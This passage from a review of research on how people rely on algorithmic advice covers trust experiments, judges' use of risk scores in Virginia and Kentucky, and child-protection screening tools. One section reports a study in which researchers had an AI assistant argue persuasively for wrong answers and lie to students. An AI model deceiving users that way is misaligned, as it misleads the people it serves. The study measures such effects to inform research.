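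*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar recovery in legal tasks. In the study, 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice, which contained an error either early or late in the sequence. Self-reported trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it recovered too. Anyone judging reliance from a trust questionnaire given just after a late error would therefore have wrongly concluded that it had fallen. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional error.

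Trust and reliance also diverged in the group's earlier experiment, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), in which participants estimated jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from either a more accurate or a less accurate model. With the more accurate model, stated trust rose over the 20 cases, while reliance held steady. Human-like explanations increased trust only with the more accurate model.

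Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), extends this work to a delivery-planning task with four sessions over two weeks. Across her studies, participants did not always adjust well when the AI's performance changed. Some early experiences anchored their behavior, so for a while they relied on the AI too much or too little. Familiarity made them more tolerant of errors, which Kahr warns may not always be appropriate.

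Trust recovers in a similar way when people read answers from a language model. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. Their trust dropped immediately, then recovered along a logarithmic curve. It made no difference whether the researchers tried to repair trust with confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or user feedback.

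Together, these experiments suggest that persistent inaccuracy does lasting damage to an algorithm's influence, but one error in a good record does not. This limits what can be concluded from Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, which gave people no later rounds in which to change their minds.

### Conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice given in conversation instead of as a number on a screen. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always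 wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant persuaded 95% of students to accept its answer if it had always been right in the first four, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The second experiment, with 128 students, gave no feedback. The corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference.

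Students were unsure about these fifth questions, with an average confidence of just over 20%. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because each student's fifth question was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant's answer was always false. Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned which students got feedback, and gave some students a one-line hint ("The correct answer is...") instead of a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

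| Type of advice | Earlier advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, students again failed to tell a good assistant from a bad one, as the 10-point gap between the two conversation groups is not statistically significant. Students who received feedback could tell the difference, but learning that an assistant was usually right didn't help them recognize its first error. Feedback even seems to have made them more vulnerable to that error, since two-thirds of them followed the assistant away from an answer they had been about 95% sure of.

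Conversation was more persuasive than the hint (42% against 17% overall). Most laboratory studies of algorithmic advice use something closer to the hint, so they may be weak evidence of how people respond to chatbots. In the fourth experiment, participants followed the AI more often than they followed human advisors (83% against 65%).

Stated trust was again a poor guide to reliance. In the second experiment, students rated the assistant that had always been wrong as incorrect more often than the one that had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Reliance was high from the first conversation and tended to fall only when students saw evidence of errors, which agrees with the older finding that people are willing to use an algorithm until they see it err. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and to trust the assistant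 more as it proved itself.

These percentages may not apply directly to a workplace. The students met the assistant five times in one sitting, and the conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. That experiment used GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since retired. The assistant was also trying to mislead people, whereas an ordinary tool makes mistakes without deliberately defending them. An advisor that is always wrong on two-option questions is as informative as one that is always right, because a person who notices the pattern can choose the other answer, but real advisors are rarely so consistent.

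### Hypothetical choices, pay and stakes

Some experiments ask people whether they would prefer an algorithm's advice, while others give them advice and observe what they do with it. Logg and Schlund (2024) propose that this difference explains much of the conflict between findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. They argue that people tend to express aversion in hypothetical scenarios but show appreciation when they make an actual judgment. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) likewise found that a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used it. The explanation can't cover every case, because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion when people chose a forecaster with real money at stake. An actual judgment in this sense is also just one that the participant really makes, and it may affect nobody else.

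Researchers usually use pay to stand in for real consequences. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Roughly two in five (the review's categories don't quite add up) mentioned only a flat payment, with no performance bonus. Researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amount. Kaur and colleagues argue that money can replace the perceived stakes of the decision as participants' main motive.

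One study paid £3.75 per completion, which it equated to £7.09 an hour, implying about 32 minutes of work. A participant who accepted every recommendation and finished in 16 minutes would double her hourly rate, and researchers might interpret her haste as trust in the AI. She could save the same time by ignoring the advice and keeping her first answers, which would look like aversion. A bonus for accuracy gives participants a reason to be careful, but a study that offers one still doesn't show how they would behave if a mistake could get them fired.

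The advice is also usually free. A 2022 review by Mahmud and colleagues covers 80 empirical studies related to algorithm aversion, only two of which concern the cost of advice. At work, reading and checking a recommendation takes time away from other cases.

Researchers can also raise the stakes in the scenarios they give participants. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, studied how 364 people responded to AI errors in military security and on social media. A military scenario may make people take an error more seriously, but the error has no real military consequences. *Trust and reliance on AI* describes an experiment that goes further, using incentives to study whether people follow bad AI advice to the detriment of others as well as themselves. Such an experiment can put another person's payment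 at risk, but no ethics board would let it risk that person's health or liberty.

### What simulated experiments do well

Simulated experiments can answer some questions that field studies can't, because the researcher knows the right answer to every problem and can tell whether following the advice was a mistake. Jones and colleagues knew that every student who changed her answer in the third experiment had given up a correct one. A court, by contrast, never finds out whether a defendant it detained would have come back for trial.

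Researchers can also set the quality of the advice, as Leffrang and colleagues did in the flood game. In a workplace, a tool's errors often occur in unusual or difficult cases. If staff rely on it less in those cases, the cause could be the errors or the difficulty of the work.

Random assignment is straightforward when the decisions are simulated, and Jones and colleagues used it to establish that feedback made the difference. Because they could tell the students the correct answers afterward, they could also study an assistant that was always wrong, which a hospital could not do with patients.

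### What they leave out

None of these experiments reproduces professional accountability. Participants in the experiment by Kahr and colleagues estimated jail time without having to justify a sentence to an appeal court or a newspaper, as a judge does. A judge might follow a recommendation she doubts because departing from it would be harder to defend.

These studies also lack the pressure of a full workload. Participants who have five short conversations, or make a few predictions a day, have time to think about each piece of advice. A worker with a full caseload may accept recommendations to get through the cases, or stop reading them.

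Participants also usually decide alone. Jones and colleagues told students not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. In an office, asking a colleague about a doubtful recommendation is often sensible, and staff may learn from each other which recommendations to ignore.

The decisions also have no serious consequences for third parties. In the flood game, a dam one centimeter too high cost participants the same 50 tokens as a dam one centimeter too low. Leffrang and colleagues begin their paper with the July 2021 flood in Germany, which killed more than 100 people and in which the people in charge reacted too late to forecasters' warnings. An official who remembers that flood would probably rather prepare too much than too little, so she might follow a high forecast even from an algorithm she did not trust.

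## Judges using risk scores in Virginia and Kentucky

Judges, unlike participants in those experiments, answer to voters, legislators and reporters for their decisions. Many American courts now give judges a risk score, a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, but leave the decision to the judge. Virginia and Kentucky introduced scores statewide, and researchers have used years of court records to study how judges used them.

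### The Virginia score and the judge's discretion

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and decided to use a risk score to do it. Its sentencing commission piloted a score in six judicial circuits and launched a revised version statewide on July 1, 2002.

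The commission built the score by studying the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years. Stevenson and Doleac describe the score as a sum of points for criminal record, age, sex, employment, marital status and a few other facts. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more previous incarcerations as an adult.

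The score covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and who would go to jail or prison under the ordinary sentencing guidelines. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet. If the total is below a cutoff, a box on the cover page labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked. The alternative, called diversion, is probation or another sentence outside jail, or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison.

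A judge can ignore the tick without giving a reason. Virginia's judges must justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only adds diversion to the sentences within the guidelines, so the original jail or prison term remains acceptable. The worksheets also give the judge little information about risk, because the score ranks defendants against one another and doesn't give the probability that any of them will reoffend.

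Judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers all respond to the score. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers often agree on a sentence for the judge to approve. They can see the score while they negotiate. Any effect of the score on sentences therefore combines its effects on judges and prosecutors.

### Influence at the cutoff, no change overall

The gap of 6 percentage points in incarceration at the cutoff, described earlier, shows that the tick affected sentencing. This comparison would be misleading if officials had adjusted scores to get favored defendants under the cutoff, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of that. People on the two sides of the cutoff had similar ages, records and recommended sentences.

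Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether the score changed sentencing across the state. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing defendants who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after its adoption. A fall in incarceration among only the eligible defendants would suggest that the score was responsible, while an equal fall in both groups would probably have another cause. The estimates below come from the online appendix to the 2024 journal version of their paper and use 64,675 cases.

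| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated change after adoption | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Sentence length | about +4% | about 2% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | 0.5 points |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for reoffending excludes a fall of more than about 0.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the 12 to 16% of nonviolent offenders who were convicted of a new felony within three years. A few estimates in the 2019 working paper give weak evidence of fewer new charges after five to seven years. But sentences in that sample may also have risen slightly, and people who are locked up have fewer chances to reoffend.

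Researchers had expected much larger benefits. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. The simulation concerned bail and gave the algorithm the final decision, whereas Virginia left the decision to judges, who could ignore the advice.

Virginia meant the score only to reduce punishment, but judges also seem to have treated the missing tick as advice. The score made them more lenient with low-risk defendants, but they were apparently harsher with those who scored above the cutoff, so individual sentences could change while the average stayed the same.

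Something similar happened with a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended range, by 50, 100 or 300%. Defendants just above the lowest cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But after the score was adopted, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gives them something to point to if a person they treated leniently reoffends. Laboratory studies would miss this use of advice, which might explain the greater leniency, though sex offenses made up just 3% of cases.

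### Leniency toward young defendants

When the risk score recommended diversion, Virginia judges followed the recommendation only 44% of the time. Even this figure overstates the score's influence, because judges were already diverting 34% of all eligible defendants before Virginia adopted the score (Stevenson and Doleac 2018, policy brief for the American Constitution Society), and probably a higher share of low-risk defendants.

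A judge might override the score because she knows something about the defendant's risk that the score leaves out. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built a second prediction model and compared defendants who had the same official score and recommended sentence. The second model's rating did not help predict which defendants the judge would divert. But the model used much the same court records as the official score, so the test couldn't detect knowledge that the judge had gained from watching the defendant or hearing from a relative.

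The defendant's age was a much better predictor of diversion. At the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones. They were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people.

This leniency greatly reduced the score's effect on young defendants. After its adoption, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation, and found a relative rise of 15 points. This estimate depends on how they define compliance, such as whether a diverted defendant who was facing prison gets no time at all or a year in jail. Four alternative definitions in the appendix to the journal version give rises of between 8 and 16 points. By these figures, judges' discretion prevented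 between half and three-quarters of the simulated increase.

Young people reoffend more often, so a judge who wanted only to prevent crime would be wrong to favor them. But American courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the grounds that young people are more impulsive and less to blame. A judge can believe the score's prediction about a 20-year-old and still think prison would be unjust.

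Other departures from the score are harder to defend. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable change in racial disparities statewide after the state adopted the score. But among the half of judges who appeared to respond most to the score, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Part of this increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and the rest came from judges being more willing to show leniency to high-scoring white defendants than to high-scoring Black defendants.

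The score was also a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model from a wider set of court records, but its AUC was only 0.591. A judge who ignored the score therefore lost little predictive accuracy, especially if she could already see the defendant's age and criminal record in the file.

### Did judges use the score less over time?

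The 2019 working paper reports that judges' use of the score appeared to decline on two measures. The jump in sentences at the cutoff, estimated separately for overlapping two-year periods, was largest in fiscal years 2003–2004, the first two years of statewide use. It had already shrunk in 2004–2005 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also gradually fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

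The abstract of the 2024 journal version, by contrast, doesn't mention a decline. In it, Stevenson and Doleac emphasize that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, in ways that suggest "alternative objectives". The online appendix doesn't analyze use in later years either. The decline is therefore best treated as a working-paper result, and there are several other reasons to be careful with it.

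The estimates of the jump at the cutoff are all imprecise. In the journal appendix, the estimate for the first two years is about twice its standard error, so it barely passes the usual test of significance. If the true effect had then halved and the later samples were about as large, most later estimates would have failed that test even though the score still had some influence.

The commission also raised the cutoff by three points on July 1, 2004, the first day of fiscal year 2005. People near the new cutoff therefore had higher scores than those near the old one, and the low-risk group included people who would not have qualified before. This might have reduced both measures even if judges had not changed their minds about the score. Stevenson and Doleac note that the change affected too few defendants for them to evaluate it, so the effect may have been small. But the change came just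 as the jump at the cutoff began to shrink.

Turnover among judges is another possible explanation. Both measures pool all the judges, so they can't distinguish a judge who stopped looking at the score from one who retired and was replaced by someone without the original training. Prosecutors and the treatment programs that make diversion practical also change. The share diverted is also an agreement rate, so it would fall if judges became harsher toward everyone.

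Stevenson and Doleac offer two explanations. Judges may have focused on the score at first because it was new and training sessions reminded them to use it, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful. Some judges clearly had a low opinion of the score. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, one judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics", and only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

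None of this shows that judges lost trust in the score after seeing it make mistakes, as participants did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. A Virginia judge might hear that someone she had diverted was back in court, but she would never find out that someone she had imprisoned would not have reoffended. She might therefore come to distrust low scores more than high ones, although neither of the working paper's measures could detect this.

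### Kentucky's brief rise in releases

Kentucky judges use risk scores when deciding bail. The state had used some form of pretrial score inconsistently since the 1970s. A 2011 law required judges to consider the score and made release without a cash deposit the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges could still set cash bail if they disagreed.

According to Stevenson and Doleac's policy brief, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge granted release without a deposit to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did.

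Researchers who stopped after six months might have concluded that the reform had modestly increased releases. But the later fall is weaker evidence about reliance, because the brief plots the release rate over time with no comparison group. Judges may have gone back to their old habits, but police could also have begun arresting people for more serious offenses. The release rate also depends on whether defendants can afford the bail judges set.

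In Albright's study, which does have a comparison group, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by Kentucky judges by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. This is compatible with a small statewide change, because a recommendation can have a large effect on close cases and hardly any on the rest. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. In Weitzner's model, by contrast, workers sometimes override an algorithm to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation can apparently lead people to follow advice or to ignore it, depending on which is more likely to draw blame from observers.

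Judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendations. As a result, lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail. A statewide average would hide both this effect and the difference between a judge who almost always follows the default and one who almost never does.

Judges in other states also override recommendations frequently. *Judging Risk* describes litigation over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, where a federal judge found that county judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In New Jersey, by contrast, jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score, though the reform changed much else about bail, so the fall can't be attributed to the score alone. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governors appoint its judges and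 that both recent governors supported the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges are elected.

### Randomized advice to one judge

The Dane County trial avoids many of these problems because it randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation. As described earlier, the advice influenced individual decisions but hardly changed the overall rate of cash bail, a result similar to Virginia's.

The trial is much less informative about whether the judge's response changed with use. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* tested for carry-over from one case to the next and found nothing significant, but it may have had too little data to detect an effect. The trial's main effect, a 5.6-point rise in agreement, had a standard error of 2.0. If advice in earlier cases had shifted the judge's later decisions by half as much, 2.8 points, and researchers could measure that shift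 just as precisely, they would find a significant result less than a third of the time. Raji and Liu separately object that the test is for the wrong kind of effect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the algorithm alone would have made worse decisions than the judge. This may be partly because the algorithm was harsher. The trial's counts imply that it recommended cash bail in about 36% of the cases where the judge did not see its advice, while the judge imposed it in only 25%. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk quite well and still make bad decisions if its cutoff for cash bail is too low.

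### Which overrides improve decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) separates judges' severity from their skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial score.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them (20%) miss court or are arrested for a new crime. The researchers set the algorithm's cutoff so that it would also release 70. If 11 of those 70 (about 16%) would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate. Her leniency can't explain the difference, because she and the algorithm release the same number of people. However, the algorithm's 70 would include some people she detained, and nobody observed what they would have done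 if released. Because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, Angelova and colleagues could estimate those missing outcomes from the records of other judges who released similar people.

On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Almost 70% of all judges would have done better by overriding at random. These results strongly support the laboratory claim that people generally fail to tell good advice from bad, though they also show that some professionals can.

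The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an employer could not identify them by their override rates. They had about the same amount of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the skilled judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked.

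After a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in their next cases. The skilled judges largely ignored such arrests. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants reacted to the algorithm's own mistakes, but the less skilled judges departed from its advice after a bad outcome in a different case, which gave them almost no information about the current defendant.

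### Overrides that serve another aim

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. The concept is useful when the algorithm predicts the same thing the person is trying to get right. In the airline task, participants were trying to rank states correctly, so a participant who rejected the algorithm's more accurate ranking was making a mistake by her own standard. Virginia's score predicts felony convictions, but a judge passing sentence must also consider what punishment the defendant deserves. If she diverts a 20-year-old with a high score because he is young, she may be giving the prediction the weight it warrants and also considering what he deserves.

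Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city are closer to laboratory tasks, because the law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, which is also what the algorithm predicts. An override that makes the prediction less accurate is therefore a mistake by the law's standard. Some judges may still pursue other aims, and Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail young people to influence bail decisions too. But Angelova and colleagues found that judges' skill varied about as much when they looked separately at defendants of different ages, races and charges. The judges who predicted poorly also widened racial disparities, so a preference for racial fairness doesn't explain their errors.

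Judges may have reasons other than dislike of algorithms for an override that serves no legal aim. An elected judge who sets cash bail for a low-risk defendant may believe the score but fear bad publicity if it turns out to be wrong. The racial differences in Virginia don't look like simple aversion either, because judges departed from the same score more readily for some defendants than for others.

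*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) is based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing score and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The study attributes this to organizational factors rather than distrust of algorithms. These factors include local customs about the reports that judges read before sentencing, and changes that the state's sentencing commission made to the score after years of resistance. Even a judge who trusts a score has no reason to rely on it if it gives her no new information.

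Other officials may depart from a risk score before a judge makes a decision. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, observed pretrial officers and found that personal, professional and organizational pressures led them to override the algorithm's recommendations. A judge who then accepts an officer's advice may appear to be following the algorithm even though the officer overrode it.

Researchers could distinguish these cases more easily if judges recorded their own estimate of a defendant's risk before and after seeing the score. A judge whose estimate moved toward the score but whose sentence stayed the same would be pursuing another aim, while one whose estimate hardly moved might be discounting the algorithm. Virginia's database records the score and the sentence, but not the judge's own estimate.

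## Child-protection call screeners using a risk score

Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm. Child-protection call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, appear to have done better. They handle reports of suspected abuse or neglect and help decide which families the county should investigate. A bad decision may leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless and intrusive investigation.

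### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In August 2016, the county began giving screeners a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool combines two models. One predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years if it investigates, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again within two years if it doesn't. Each model scores every child from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest of these scores. If a girl scores 15 for removal and 1 for a new report, and her brother scores 3 and 10, the screener sees 15.

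The score summarizes county records about the people involved, such as past child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public benefits, but doesn't account for what the caller has just alleged. The screener knows the allegation and can look up the records herself. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that she gathers the facts and recommends a decision before running the tool. A supervisor then reviews the report and the score and makes the final decision.

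A removal score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a supervisor can still decline to investigate if they document the reasons. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors overrode the label for 21% of labeled children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports overrides in 34% of labeled cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the tool went live, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for cases that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. The rise began in the tool's first month and lasted through the end of 2017. The tool displayed some wrong scores during those 17 months.

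### A fault that displayed wrong scores

Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a score could leave out part of a family's history. After the county eventually found and disclosed the fault, researchers could calculate the score that the models would have given each family with the right inputs. Even that corrected score could be a poor prediction.

No county could ethically show screeners false scores to see what happened to the children. The fault showed them false scores by accident, which created a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control vary what they want to study. If two families both had a displayed score of 12 but one should have had an 18, a screener who simply followed the score would treat them alike.

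Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because after visiting, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others. Cases that qualified for the mandatory label had about the same chance of investigation whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

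Scores that were too high made less difference. Screeners departed from them noticeably only at the top of the scale, where they investigated 57% of cases mistakenly labeled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases labeled mandatory.

Screeners could have produced this pattern without judging the advice, so although it looks like appropriate reliance, it doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory claim that people can't tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad. Suppose 60% of the calls with scores that were too low involved an alarming allegation, compared with 30% of the other calls. A screener who investigated every alarming allegation and no other calls would investigate 60% of the first group and 30% of the second without ever looking at the score.

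The fault was not random, which makes this explanation more plausible. In a follow-up study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) could partly predict from a family's characteristics how wrong its score would be. They also compared cases with the same correct score, controlling for allegation type, month and screener. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. If screeners had only been recognizing the fault and correcting for it, they would have investigated these cases equally often. Once investigated, the families whose scores were too low also had higher odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. They were probably at greater risk in ways that even the correct score missed, and screeners may have been responding to that.

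The follow-up also found a hint of automation bias. In 41 cases, the fault gave a family a mandatory label it should not have had. Screeners investigated these cases more often than similar unlabeled ones (p = 0.02, above the paper's 0.01 threshold), and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This is compatible with the 57% figure, because screeners can resist a wrong label more often than a right one and still be swayed by it.

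It is unclear how much the displayed score itself changed decisions. After the tool arrived, screeners investigated high-risk cases more often even when the fault had suppressed the mandatory label. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these cases still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general.

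### Racial disparities and the use of context

Screeners who correct a tool's errors may still treat families unfairly. Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. Under that policy, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher under the workers' decisions.

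County staff then told the researchers that some of the data were unreliable, including the children's identification numbers. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
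| Tool alone (every score of 15 or more) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The workers' gap was still less than half the tool's. But it had been almost as small before the county adopted the tool, so the workers mostly kept the gap from widening and did little to narrow it. Even this result differs from what Albright found among Kentucky judges, and Riley notes the same contrast between child welfare and the courts.

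The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to the tool, because the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues corrected for this by setting the tool's investigation rate equal to the workers'. The gap between cases with and without a Black child was then 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for the workers.

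A smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions, since choosing families to investigate by lottery would produce no gap. The evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right more often than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%), but with the corrected data it was right slightly less often (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. Both comparisons also rely on proxy outcomes, such as later removal from home, which an investigation can affect.

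In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the office to find out why workers disagreed with the tool. One screener recommended against investigating a family that had the maximum score of 20, because the child was already in custody. Another recommended investigating a mother of four, whose case had a middling score of 11, because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, a recent truancy case and serious dental problems. She said that one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

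Nine of the 13 said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies and too low if they had little. Black families in the county have more such contact on average, so a worker who corrected for this error would reduce the racial gap even without considering race. GroupLens' blog post about the study (2022) gives the example of a worker who dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the current report. Some screeners did consider race, because they believed that people report Black families more readily.

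The interviews are weaker evidence than the observations. They took place three years after the decisions in the table, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed workers figures on the racial gap before asking how they made fair decisions, which may have encouraged the workers to explain the result in hindsight.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized whether child-protection workers saw a risk score in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The tool was similar to Allegheny's. It used past records to predict whether the county would remove a child from home within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. Teams of about five workers listened to the full allegation, looked up the score and then agreed on a decision. They were free to ignore the score.

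The trial randomized households, covering 4,681 children. When a household was first reported, the software assigned it to have its scores either shown or hidden, and kept that assignment for any later reports. When scores were available, the teams wrote them down in at least 73% of cases.

Seeing a risk score seemed to change which families teams chose to investigate, although they investigated about 30% of children with or without it. An agreement rate would have suggested that the tool had no influence, because teams didn't become more likely to investigate children with high scores. With the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Children the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterward, though this difference fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

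Grimon and Mills linked the county's files to hospital records from across the state to see what happened to the children. They combined six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or exposure to drugs, into an index of harm.

| Outcome when teams could see the score | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
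| Hospital admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to substance exposure | −44% | 0.063 |
| Urgent hospital visits | −13% | 0.112 |

The results are encouraging but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for injury admissions runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. All six types of visit became less common, but none of the changes is statistically significant on its own. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them. They found no clear effect on new reports or removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

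For 11% of the children assigned to have their scores shown, the tool was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to use it. These children's outcomes were similar to those of the control group, as we would expect if the benefit came from seeing the score.

Although teams didn't follow the score, it may have helped by saving them the work of piecing together a family's history. When they could see it, they mentioned siblings and custody more often in their notes, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that separate current events from past ones. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were judging whether another investigation would help, which is a different question from whether the child was at high risk. Of the children with the highest score,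 30% had already been investigated in the previous year.

The findings on race are weaker. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated both at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in disparities in harm between groups of children. Grimon and Mills later traced this result to an error in how their statistical software ran the test, and the corrected estimates are not distinguishable from zero.

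The trial also can't show how reliance changed with use. Workers saw scores for only some families, so Raji and Liu's objection to the Dane County trial applies here too. If workers applied what they learned from the scores to the other families, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit. The reduction in harm was similar across the first three quarters of the trial and absent in the last, but children who entered late had little time to appear in hospital records.

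Other evaluations don't settle whether the benefits would recur elsewhere. Grimon and Mills describe a 2022 trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues of a similar tool, which found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was also too small to detect effects on children. A 2024 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which had no random assignment, found smaller racial disparities but less clear effects on children's welfare.

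### What the screeners knew that the model did not

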